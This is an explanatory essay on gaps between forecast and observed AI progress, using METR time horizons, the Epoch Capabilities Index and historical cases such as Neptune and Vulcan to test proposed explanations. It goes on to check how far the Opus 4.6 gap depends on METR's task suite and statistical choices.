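# Explaining gaps between forecast and observed AI progress

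## Forecasts of AI progress and how they miss

A forecast of AI progress predicts the value of some measure of AI capability on a later date. The measure might be a benchmark score or the length of programming job that the best system can finish. AI developers and governments use such forecasts to judge how soon they will need particular safeguards. The forecasts are often wrong. The gap is the difference between the forecast value and the observed one, and progress can be faster or slower than expected.

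People usually explain a gap between forecast and observed progress by naming an unmodelled factor, a cause that the forecasting model left out or held constant. Common examples are a new training method, extra computation, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Such an explanation may well be right, but it is always available, because anyone can propose a cause with an effect as large as the gap. Checking it starts with establishing exactly what the forecast predicted and how the measure of progress works.

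### Three ways to forecast

The simplest forecasting method extends a past trend. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured the "time horizon" of leading models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that the time horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days; an earlier version of the paper gave 212). The paper extended this trend to forecast that models would handle tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The method uses only the date to make its forecast and doesn't explain why the time horizon grows.

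A second method forecasts AI progress from its inputs, such as computation and research effort. The "bio-anchors" framework of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, as Kwa and colleagues summarise it, related training computation to the length of task that AI would have to master before it transformed the world. Deriving a date from this relationship also requires a forecast of how fast training computation will grow, and that rate has been unsteady. One early estimate put the doubling time at 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Kwa and colleagues cite 6 to 10 months for the years since GPT-2 (2019).

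Expert judgement often combines a trend with an adjustment that nobody else can recompute. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such forecast, made in January 2026, of the best time horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth looked as if it might be faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

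### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's suite holds about 230 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be worked out from examples. An eight-hour task asks for custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator run 30 times faster. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length; where it has no usable timing, a researcher estimates one. The AI system then attempts each task several times. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the analysts fit one curve per system:

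p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted to the system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and, together with h, the horizon at every other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). In the 2025 paper, this was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 59 minutes for its 50% horizon.

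METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a system with a two-hour horizon can replace two hours of human labour with 50% reliability, and that the system itself is usually much faster. Readers often misinterpret the horizon as the length of time the system can work alone.

Charts of the time horizon nearly always use a logarithmic scale. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is about 200 times as long. On an ordinary axis 20 centimetres tall, GPT-4 would sit one millimetre above the bottom and every earlier model would be too low to see. On a log axis each doubling takes up the same height, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line. The scale also suits the measurement errors, which behave more like factors ("twice too high") than fixed numbers of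 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the choice some empirical support, reporting that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The log scale also changes what counts as a miss. The January forecaster expected 24 hours by December, about 2.2 doublings from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in METR's January table. Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached 12 hours in early February, which is only half of the forecast in hours but already 1.2 of the 2.2 doublings.

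The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into a single score per model using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In this technique, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do a task, whereas the ECI estimates ability and difficulty together from the benchmark scores alone, so its points have no unit. In Epoch AI's published table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, neither with an uncertainty interval, so these two models evidently fix the scale. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so 150 is not "15% better" than 130. The frontier has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

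Because ECI scores are estimated jointly, adding new benchmarks or models can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 in one edition of Epoch's data and 153.99 in another. The difference equals almost a month of progress at 14 points a year, so careful forecasters specify the edition when they forecast in ECI points.

### Where a missing factor can hide

Almost any quantitative forecast has the form

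y = f(x; θ) + error

where y is the measure, x stands for the inputs, θ for the numbers that the forecaster estimated from past data and then held fixed, and the error for scatter that the model doesn't try to explain. For METR's trend, y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and x is the release date. θ consists of a starting level a and a slope b:

log₂ h = a + b · date + error, with 1/b = 207 days

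The gap is the observed y minus f(x; θ). An unmodelled factor can get into it at three places.

A forecast may miss because its model leaves out a variable. Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3, early "reasoning models" that write out long intermediate steps before they answer, began to use more computation when answering. A model built on training computation alone has no variable for that. If the forecaster instead had the right inputs but guessed their future values wrongly, putting in the actual values closes the gap. A pure trend line leaves out every cause, but this does no harm as long as the causes together keep growing as they did before.

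It may also be a θ that the forecaster assumed was constant but that changed. Kwa and colleagues expect substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would raise b. Their other example, training models by trial and reward to carry out long sequences of actions, is harder to classify. It could raise the growth rate for years, or it could give a single boost from easy gains, after which growth slows again.

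Finally, a gap may come from how people measure y. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Anyone who had forecast the horizon correctly on the old scale and checked it on the new one would have found the result 55% above the forecast, solely because the measurement had changed.

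Telling which of these happened requires more data than a single gap. Suppose the frontier is one doubling above the forecast line after a year. The cause could be an extra input worth one doubling, a forecast slope that was too low by one doubling a year, or human timings for the hardest tasks that are twice as long as they should be.

### Misses of level, slope and date

A forecast misses on level when progress runs parallel to the forecast line but above or below it, so the gap stays the same size on a log scale. It misses on slope when the growth rate is wrong, so the gap widens every month. Epoch AI finds that ECI growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, which would mean that older straight-line forecasts missed on slope. A miss on date is the same gap measured in time, as how much earlier or later than forecast the measure reached a given value.

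When forecasting a distant date, an error in the growth rate matters far more than an error in the current level. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, a horizon of one working month is eight doublings, or about 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

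Some large uncertainties about the length of the time horizon have little effect on its trend. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so the horizon may be far shorter than published if it is measured by how long an expert insider would take. If that factor is about the same for all tasks, adjusting for it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, but if it differs between short and long tasks, the adjustment would bend the line.

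### One gap in numbers

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR estimates its time horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. If time horizons double every 207 days, they double 346 / 207 = 1.67 times over that period, growing by a factor of 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2. The forecast time horizon for 5 February 2026 is therefore about 3.2 hours.

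METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, about 3.8 times as long. The ratio is approximate because METR corrected its model in March 2026, after producing the 60-minute figure but before producing the 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Way of stating the gap | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Level on 5 February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12.0 hours (1.9 doublings higher) |
| Date at which the horizon reaches 12 hours | March 2027 | February 2026 (13 months earlier) |
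| Doubling time between the two models | 207 days | about 97 days |

All three rows describe the same gap. Two data points are not enough to tell a sudden jump from steadily faster growth. Uncertainty in the doubling time doesn't close the gap, because the ends of the 95% interval, 166 and 240 days, give forecasts of 4.2 and 2.7 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point, was already above the long-run line, so starting from the line itself would have lowered the forecast and widened the gap.

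The size and even the sign of a gap depend on the forecast, so "faster than expected" is an incomplete claim unless the forecast is specified. With the 89-day doubling time that METR fitted to models released since 2024, the same calculation gives 15 hours, and Opus 4.6 falls short of the forecast. On the ECI, the two models score 141.80 and 154.98. Adding Epoch's 14 points a year to the first score gives 155.1 by the second model's release date, so there is practically no gap. Neither comparison is a fair test, because both rates come from fits that include much of the period in question, and nobody had them in February 2025.

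### Three readings of a gap

The gap of 1.9 doublings may come from chance, measurement error, a real cause that the forecast left out, or a mixture of these. Their contributions add up on a log scale. For example, if the measured horizon is 25% too high, that error accounts for about 0.3 of a doubling.

Chance could account for nearly all of the factor of 3.8 if the measurements understated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and overstated Opus 4.6's. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval, 106 minutes, the forecast becomes 5.6 hours. METR says that its intervals often span a factor of two each way, so Opus 4.6's true horizon might be 6 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over short periods, because the intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially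 even though the second model is plainly better.

Kwa and colleagues offer a partial answer. Because all the models are tested on the same tasks, an unusually easy or hard selection moves all their horizons together, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single value. This helps less when comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.6, because their horizons depend on different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depends mainly on tasks of around an hour, while Opus 4.6's depends mainly on the longest tasks. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, 5 of which had human timings.

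An examination of a gap between forecast and observed progress should start with measurement, because a test for chance takes the recorded values and their scatter as given, and errors in those values would make the test unreliable. Chance should come second, because there is no point in looking for the cause of a change in trend that may not have happened. A missing cause should come last, because this explanation is the most flexible of the three and a search will nearly always turn up something. This order does not rank the explanations by probability. A forecaster may strongly suspect from the first day, and correctly, that a new training method caused the gap, and still need the first two checks to know whether it has to account for two doublings or half of one.

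## When a new factor explains a miss and when it only rescues the forecast

In the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a failed forecast by proposing a cause nobody had observed. Only one proposal was correct, though the two looked very similar when he made them.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers forecast a planet's position from Newton's law of gravitation and the pull of the Sun and the other known planets. Jean-Baptiste Delambre published tables of these forecasts in 1792, and MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* describes how Uranus began to depart from its predicted positions. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He used the discrepancies to calculate where that planet should be, and presented the result to the French Academy on 31 August 1846. According to the American Physical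 Society, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin pointed their telescope there on 23 September and found Neptune in less than an hour. By Le Verrier's own reckoning, the planet was 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, less than two widths of the full Moon.

Mercury's orbit also departed from the forecast. Its perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier added up those pulls and found that they didn't account for all of the movement. Later astronomers calculated the unexplained part as 43.0 arcseconds per century (Sheehan and Misch, 2016, *A special centennial*). At that rate, the perihelion would take about three million years to circle the Sun. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" inside Mercury's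 orbit (quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*).

Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and several people believed they had seen it. According to Wikipedia's *Vulcan (hypothetical planet)*, Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier in December 1859 that he had watched it cross the Sun that March. Two experienced astronomers, Watson and Swift, later reported it too, but the astrophysicist Koberlein notes that further observations did not agree with theirs and that some sightings turned out to be stars close to the Sun. Theodor von Oppolzer calculated that Vulcan would cross the Sun in 1879, but it never appeared, according to IFLScience. Le Verrier had died in 1877, still convinced the planet existed, according to MacTutor. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted an extra advance of 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury without an extra planet. Newton's law, which Le Verrier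 had held fixed both times, was the assumption that needed changing.

The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were very similar at the start. Both kept Newton's law and added unseen matter that astronomers could look for with a telescope. The success with Neptune even made Vulcan more credible. The main early difference was how specific Le Verrier was. He named one place in the sky to look for the planet disturbing Uranus, but for Mercury he left open whether the cause was one planet or many small bodies. According to Wikipedia, this was because a single planet would have to be about as big as Mercury, and astronomers were unlikely to have missed that. A belt of small bodies was harder to refute because it could explain both the orbit and why nobody had seen anything.

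### Which assumption is false?

The same method could succeed once and fail once because a failed forecast leaves a choice about what to change. The French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They need a whole group of assumptions, including the theories behind their instruments. If H is the hypothesis under test, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then:

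(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O does not happen, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic doesn't tell anyone which.

One of Duhem's examples is an optical experiment by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had claimed that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that a certain arrangement of beams would then produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's claim if they measured intensity by average potential energy instead.

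Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. Someone explaining a missed AI forecast is usually in the doctor's position. A forecast from METR's trend line combines a growth rate with assumptions about how long tasks take humans and about the choice of tasks, so a miss is evidence against the combination rather than any single part. Sometimes one part can be tested separately, as when METR ran GPT-5 on both its old and its new test set-up.

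### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

Since logic permits many repairs, Karl Popper looked for a rule to exclude the bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called a conjecture ad hoc if it is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently. He worried that such changes reduce what a theory rules out. If a forecaster responds to a miss with "progress follows the trend except when it doesn't", no future result can count against the forecast.

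The rule works less well in milder cases. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* discusses someone who believes that all bread nourishes, learns of an exception, and retreats to "all bread nourishes except that grown in a particular region of France". The amended claim is hardly less testable than the original, yet the change looks like a dodge.

Popper's own example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently turned out to be testable too. After Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald saved the ether theory by proposing that bodies contract in the direction of their motion through it. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that this hypothesis had a further observable consequence, which the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment had refuted,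 and Popper conceded the point. A change can therefore make a testable prediction and still deserve little belief.

Imre Lakatos judged whole series of changes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his theory as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. For him, a research programme has a hard core that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to fit the data. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observations confirm such predictions. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch the belt after each failure. Newton's law was the hard core in both the Uranus and Mercury cases. Adding Neptune to the belt was progressive in both senses. The Vulcan hypothesis also led to new predictions, including the crossing of 1879, but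 none came true.

Lakatos also pointed out that people can change a model even when there is no failed prediction to explain. In a passage reproduced in Oddly Influenced's *Lakatos on Newton*, he describes how Newton began with one planet moving around a fixed Sun and then let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. Newton made the change because his third law of motion, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, ruled out a fixed Sun, not because any observation had contradicted the simpler model. A forecaster is in a similar position if they say before any miss that their model leaves out the computation AI systems use when answering, and then add it once the data exist. If the forecaster adds the same variable the day after a miss, the new model may be identical, but readers have more reason to suspect that the miss determined its details.

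Lakatos's standard is hard to use for quick decisions. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but a forecaster who has just been wrong about AI progress may need to issue a new forecast within weeks.

### Data that helped to build the explanation

Elie Zahar and John Worrall looked for a standard that applies as soon as someone proposes a theory. Popper and Lakatos had given special credit to predictions of facts that nobody yet knew. Their criterion would deny general relativity credit for Mercury, since astronomers had known about the excess for decades by 1915. Zahar answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that Einstein hadn't used Mercury's orbit to construct his theory. The excess was still a test because nobody had adjusted the theory to produce 43 arcseconds.

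Worrall developed this idea for theories with adjustable numbers. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light. Physicists can pass the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands then fit the theory perfectly, but they would have fitted it at almost any spacing. Worrall concluded that such data support the theory with the wavelength filled in only if there is independent evidence for the theory's core. Once physicists have the wavelength, they can predict what the same light will do through a single slit, and if that prediction succeeds, it is evidence for the theory itself.

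Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon, which was 1.9 doublings above the extended 207-day trend. Suppose someone attributes the whole gap to AI systems that speed up AI research. They would then estimate the effect at 1.9 doublings simply because that is the size of the gap, and they could have explained a gap of 0.7 or 3.1 doublings in the same way. The good fit is therefore no evidence that the effect exists. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from an accurate forecast of the next model's horizon that uses the same estimate unchanged.

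Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why it should matter that a theorist used the data to build a theory. Observations contain errors, so a good theory will almost never fit them perfectly, and a theorist who tries for a perfect fit ends up matching the errors. This overfitting makes later predictions worse. In their example, Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. Penny cannot have overfitted data she didn't have, and her success is some evidence that she didn't overfit the first part either.

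Penny has this advantage only when others cannot see how she arrived at her theory. If both theories are open to inspection, a reader can compare their fit and complexity directly, using statistical penalties for extra parameters, and knowing who predicted what adds nothing. Outsiders often cannot see how experts reach their judgements about AI progress, so a record of past predictions is the main thing they can check.

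It is also sometimes legitimate to use the same data both to form a hypothesis and to support it. Colin Howson's counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an urn with black and white tickets in unknown proportions. If we draw many tickets and estimate the share of black ones from the share drawn, the draws strongly support the estimate even though we derived it from them. Everyone already accepts the model of random draws, and only one number is missing. METR does something similar when it fits a success curve to an AI model's results and reads off the time horizon. But someone who infers from a forecast gap that AI is accelerating AI research is also using the gap to argue that the factor exists.

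Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that fitting a theory to existing data has one advantage over predicting new data, because people are less likely to have manipulated the existing data to suit the theory. This argument has some force when the people who published a forecast also run the test that decides whether it came true.

### Rescues that turned out to be right

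A factor proposed only to explain a miss can turn out to be real. Physicists found that in one kind of radioactive decay, the electron emitted by the nucleus usually carried less energy than the nucleus had lost. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the rest. He had no other evidence for the particle, and it interacts so weakly with matter that physicists did not detect it until 1956. Anyone who rejected every factor without independent evidence would have been wrong about the neutrino until then.

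One response is to give up the notion of an ad hoc hypothesis. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* defends this view, on the grounds that scientists apply the label according to their own aesthetic sense and that later data can apparently remove the label. Schindler objects that theorists could then patch any theory at will, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

A more common reply is that a hypothesis is ad hoc only while it lacks independent support, so the neutrino hypothesis stopped being ad hoc when experiments detected the particle. On this view, the hypothesis that Neptune existed would also have been ad hoc until Galle saw the planet. Schindler objects that there is no evidence astronomers at the time thought so. He proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc when it is arbitrary, meaning that neither the theory it saves nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it rather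 than its denial. Newtonian mechanics and the irregular orbit of Uranus gave astronomers good reason to expect another planet.

His clearest contrast comes from older astronomy. Mercury never appears more than 28° from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47°. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, reproduced these limits by requiring the centres of the circles on which these planets moved to stay on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in the system gave a reason for that requirement. Copernicus's system also fits the observations, but it explains them, because both planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit and so cannot appear far from the Sun.

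By this standard the neutrino was arguably never ad hoc, because the well-supported law of conservation of energy gave physicists reason to think that something carried off the missing energy. Schindler also accepts that an ad hoc hypothesis can be correct. Max Planck, for example, proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts simply to account for the radiation of hot bodies, and physicists needed decades to find a theory that gave good reasons for this. Schindler therefore treats the rule against ad hoc hypotheses as one consideration among others, which can be set aside when nothing better fits the facts.

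Coherence does not distinguish Neptune from Vulcan, however. Newtonian mechanics gave much the same kind of reason to propose each planet, and the Vulcan hypothesis was coherent and testable but false. In AI forecasting, a plausible mechanism is likewise useful but only weak evidence that a new factor explains a miss. It is easy to give a good reason why better training methods, more computation or AI research tools might speed up progress, and just as easy to give reasons for several factors at once.

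### The same argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a gap should change one's confidence in a new factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | factor) / P(result | old model)

The prior odds compare the new factor with the old model before we consider the result. The fraction compares how probable the result was under each.

Suppose the old model gave the observed result a probability of 0.05. One proposed factor is vague, such as "AI is speeding up AI research" with no indication of how much. It makes ten outcomes equally likely, including the observed one, so each has a probability of 0.1. Another factor comes with a specific estimate of its effect, made without using the gap, and gives the observed result a probability of 0.6. Both factors start with prior odds of 1 to 10 against the old model.

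| | Vague factor | Specific factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds against the old model | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Probability of the observed result | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ratio to the old model's 0.05 | 2 | 12 |
| Posterior odds against the old model | 0.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Probability, if the old model is the only alternative | 17% | 55% |

The old model did badly, but it remains five times as probable as the vague factor. The specific factor is now slightly more probable than the old model.

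Choosing the vague factor's size after the fact to fit the gap, and then claiming a probability of 0.6, lowers the prior if the factor's supporters would have accepted other sizes. If they would have accepted any of ten, the prior odds of 1 to 10 are divided among all ten. If the sizes are equally likely, each one starts at 1 to 100, and multiplying by 12 gives the size that fits odds of only 0.12 to 1. This is the Bayesian form of Worrall's point about data used to set an adjustable number.

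A second test makes the difference between the factors clearer. Suppose that each factor predicts a second result with the same probability as before, that the old model again gives this result a probability of 0.05, and that the two results are independent under each hypothesis. If the second result occurs, the specific factor's odds rise from 1.2 to 1 to 14.4 to 1. If it doesn't, they fall to about 0.5 to 1, because the factor gave this failure a probability of 0.4 and the old model gave it 0.95. The vague factor's odds would rise to only 0.4 to 1 after a success and fall to 0.19 to 1 after a failure. Failure barely lowers its odds because it never gave the result a high probability.

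These numbers depend on judgement. The probabilities should be those a person would have given before seeing the result, and they are hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards. The calculation also compares only the hypotheses on the list. In 1859, Vulcan would have compared well with the hypothesis that Newton's law was correct and there was no unseen matter near the Sun, but nobody had yet proposed general relativity. Similarly, when a factor reaches 55% against an old forecasting model, some of that probability may belong to a cause that nobody has proposed.

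### Five questions for any proposed factor

The prior odds depend on evidence other than the gap itself, and the rest of the calculation depends on how narrowly the factor predicts what happens. That leads to five questions.

1. Is there evidence for the factor apart from the gap? Someone who had never heard of the missed forecast should be able to find it. Records of chip purchases are such evidence for extra computation. A developer's technical description can show that a new training method exists, though not yet that it had a large effect.

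2. Does its onset fit? Developers take months to train and test a model, so a tool that their engineers adopted in January can hardly explain a model released in February. The factor must also have changed. Computation grew throughout the period of METR's trend, so the trend line already includes the effect of its usual growth. "There was more computation" explains a gap only if computation grew faster than before or began to have a larger effect.

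3. Is its size right? A factor that makes time horizons 1.5 times as long accounts for 0.6 of a doubling. If the gap is 1.9 doublings, 1.3 of them still need an explanation. An effect can be too large as well. If independent evidence implies that the factor should have added four doublings, its supporters need to explain why progress was so slow. Le Verrier ran into a problem of this kind with Mercury, since a single planet large enough to account for the orbit should have been visible.

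4. What else does it predict? A real cause usually has effects in more than one place. If a training method that rewards automatically checked answers caused a jump, scores should rise more on tasks that a computer can grade than on tasks that need a human judge. Developers who didn't use the method should not show the same jump. Predictions that differ from those of rival explanations are the useful ones. "Scores will keep rising" follows from nearly all of them.

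5. What would refute it? Supporters of the factor should name a result and a date in advance. Duhem's argument implies that they will always be able to blame some other assumption, so they also need to settle beforehand which assumption they would give up. Oppolzer's calculation gave astronomers a date on which to test Vulcan, but the searches at eclipses went on after the planet failed to appear.

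The same questions apply when progress is slower than forecast. "The developers are holding back their best models" is as vague as "AI is speeding up AI research" until someone specifies which models and how much better they are.

A factor can do badly on some of the questions and still be right. When Le Verrier presented his prediction, the only evidence for Neptune was the orbit of Uranus, but he had said where to look, so astronomers could soon check it. The neutrino had no independent evidence in 1930 either, and checking it took much longer. In such cases it makes sense to give the factor a modest probability and look for a test before giving it full weight in the forecast.

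### "The benchmark is wrong"

A forecaster can also blame a miss on the measurement. This explanation is a hypothesis like the others and can rescue a forecast just as easily, though it may seem more cautious because it adds no new cause of AI progress.

A 1919 test of general relativity shows what a good case looks like. Two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to check Einstein's prediction that its gravity would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported the prediction, and a third, from Sobral in Brazil, appeared to contradict it. The astronomers rejected the third because they had determined that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends the decision because the evidence severely tested the claim that the instrument was faulty, meaning that the claim would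 probably have failed the test if it were false. Hudson disagrees, arguing that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the third result was unreliable. Both agree that the astronomers needed evidence about the instrument itself, not just an unwelcome result.

For an AI benchmark, that evidence would come from people who examine the tasks, ideally without knowing which models passed them. It matters when a fault began to affect scores, because many faults are old, and a fault that affects all models equally creates no gap. Inaccurate timings for the longest tasks could create one, because they affect recent models most. Reviewers can measure the effect by rescoring the same models on corrected tasks. If most of the gap remains, the fault was not the main cause. If the fault does explain the gap, benchmarks without it should show no comparable gap.

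Reviewers also need to check the tasks for errors when a forecast succeeds. If they check only after a miss, they will correct the errors that made forecasts look wrong and leave the ones that made other forecasts look right.

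## Checking whether the measurement produced the gap

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 1.9 doublings above the 207-day trend. METR would have got a different figure if it had used other tasks, other statistics or another scoring rule. During 2026 it published enough about these choices for readers to estimate how much of the gap depends on them.

### A new set of tasks

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 to build *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 task suite. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or easy ways for a model to pass without doing the work. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

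Estimates fell for older models, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose for newer ones, by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and much more for GPT-5. This made the trend steeper. The doubling time from 2023 onward dropped from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time from 2024 onward dropped from 109 to 89 days.

The effect is large when a forecaster compares two particular models. In the 877 days from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes on the old suite (4.7 doublings) and from 3.5 to 214 minutes on the new one (5.9 doublings). Changing the test therefore added more than one doubling of apparent progress.

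The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both fits.

METR had also switched to new testing software, so it ran some models on both systems to separate the effects of the two changes. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the tasks and random variation between runs explained most of the change.

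Neither suite gives the "true" trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. Someone who made a forecast on the old suite should ideally score it there. If that suite is too easy to measure new models, the next best option is to rerun the old models on the new tasks and refit the forecast before looking at the new model's result.

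### Choices in the statistics

METR found a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. As METR explains in its note on modelling assumptions, the code that fits each model's success curve had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's curve crosses 50% near the far end of the suite, where few tasks constrain it, and flattening the curve pushes that crossing further out. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.3 of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less. Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes already includes this correction, so the mistake can't explain the remaining gap.

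Failures on very short tasks can also make the curve too flat. METR's formula treats success on these tasks as almost certain, so when a model fails some of them, the fit flattens the whole curve. To see how much this matters, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

One remedy is to give all models the same slope. METR tested this by predicting a model's results on each family of similar tasks from its results on the other families, and the shared slope was the most accurate method METR tried. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that the shared slope did better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

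Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. METR simulated extra errors, observed how they changed the horizons, and extrapolated back to what the horizons would be with no errors. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

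Finally, about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about 2025, when frontier models' horizons were moving through the one-to-four-hour range and METR had only 14 tasks of that length.

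Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the starting point for the forecast of 3.2 hours. METR's alternative choices generally change the horizons of earlier models much less than Opus 4.6's, so it is reasonable to leave the forecast where it is and see what happens to the gap:

| Treatment of the data | Opus 4.6's horizon | Gap above the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12.0 hours | 1.9 doublings |
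| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 1.5 doublings |
| One slope for all models | about 8.4 hours | 1.4 doublings |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 1.3 doublings |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5.3 hours | 0.7 doublings |

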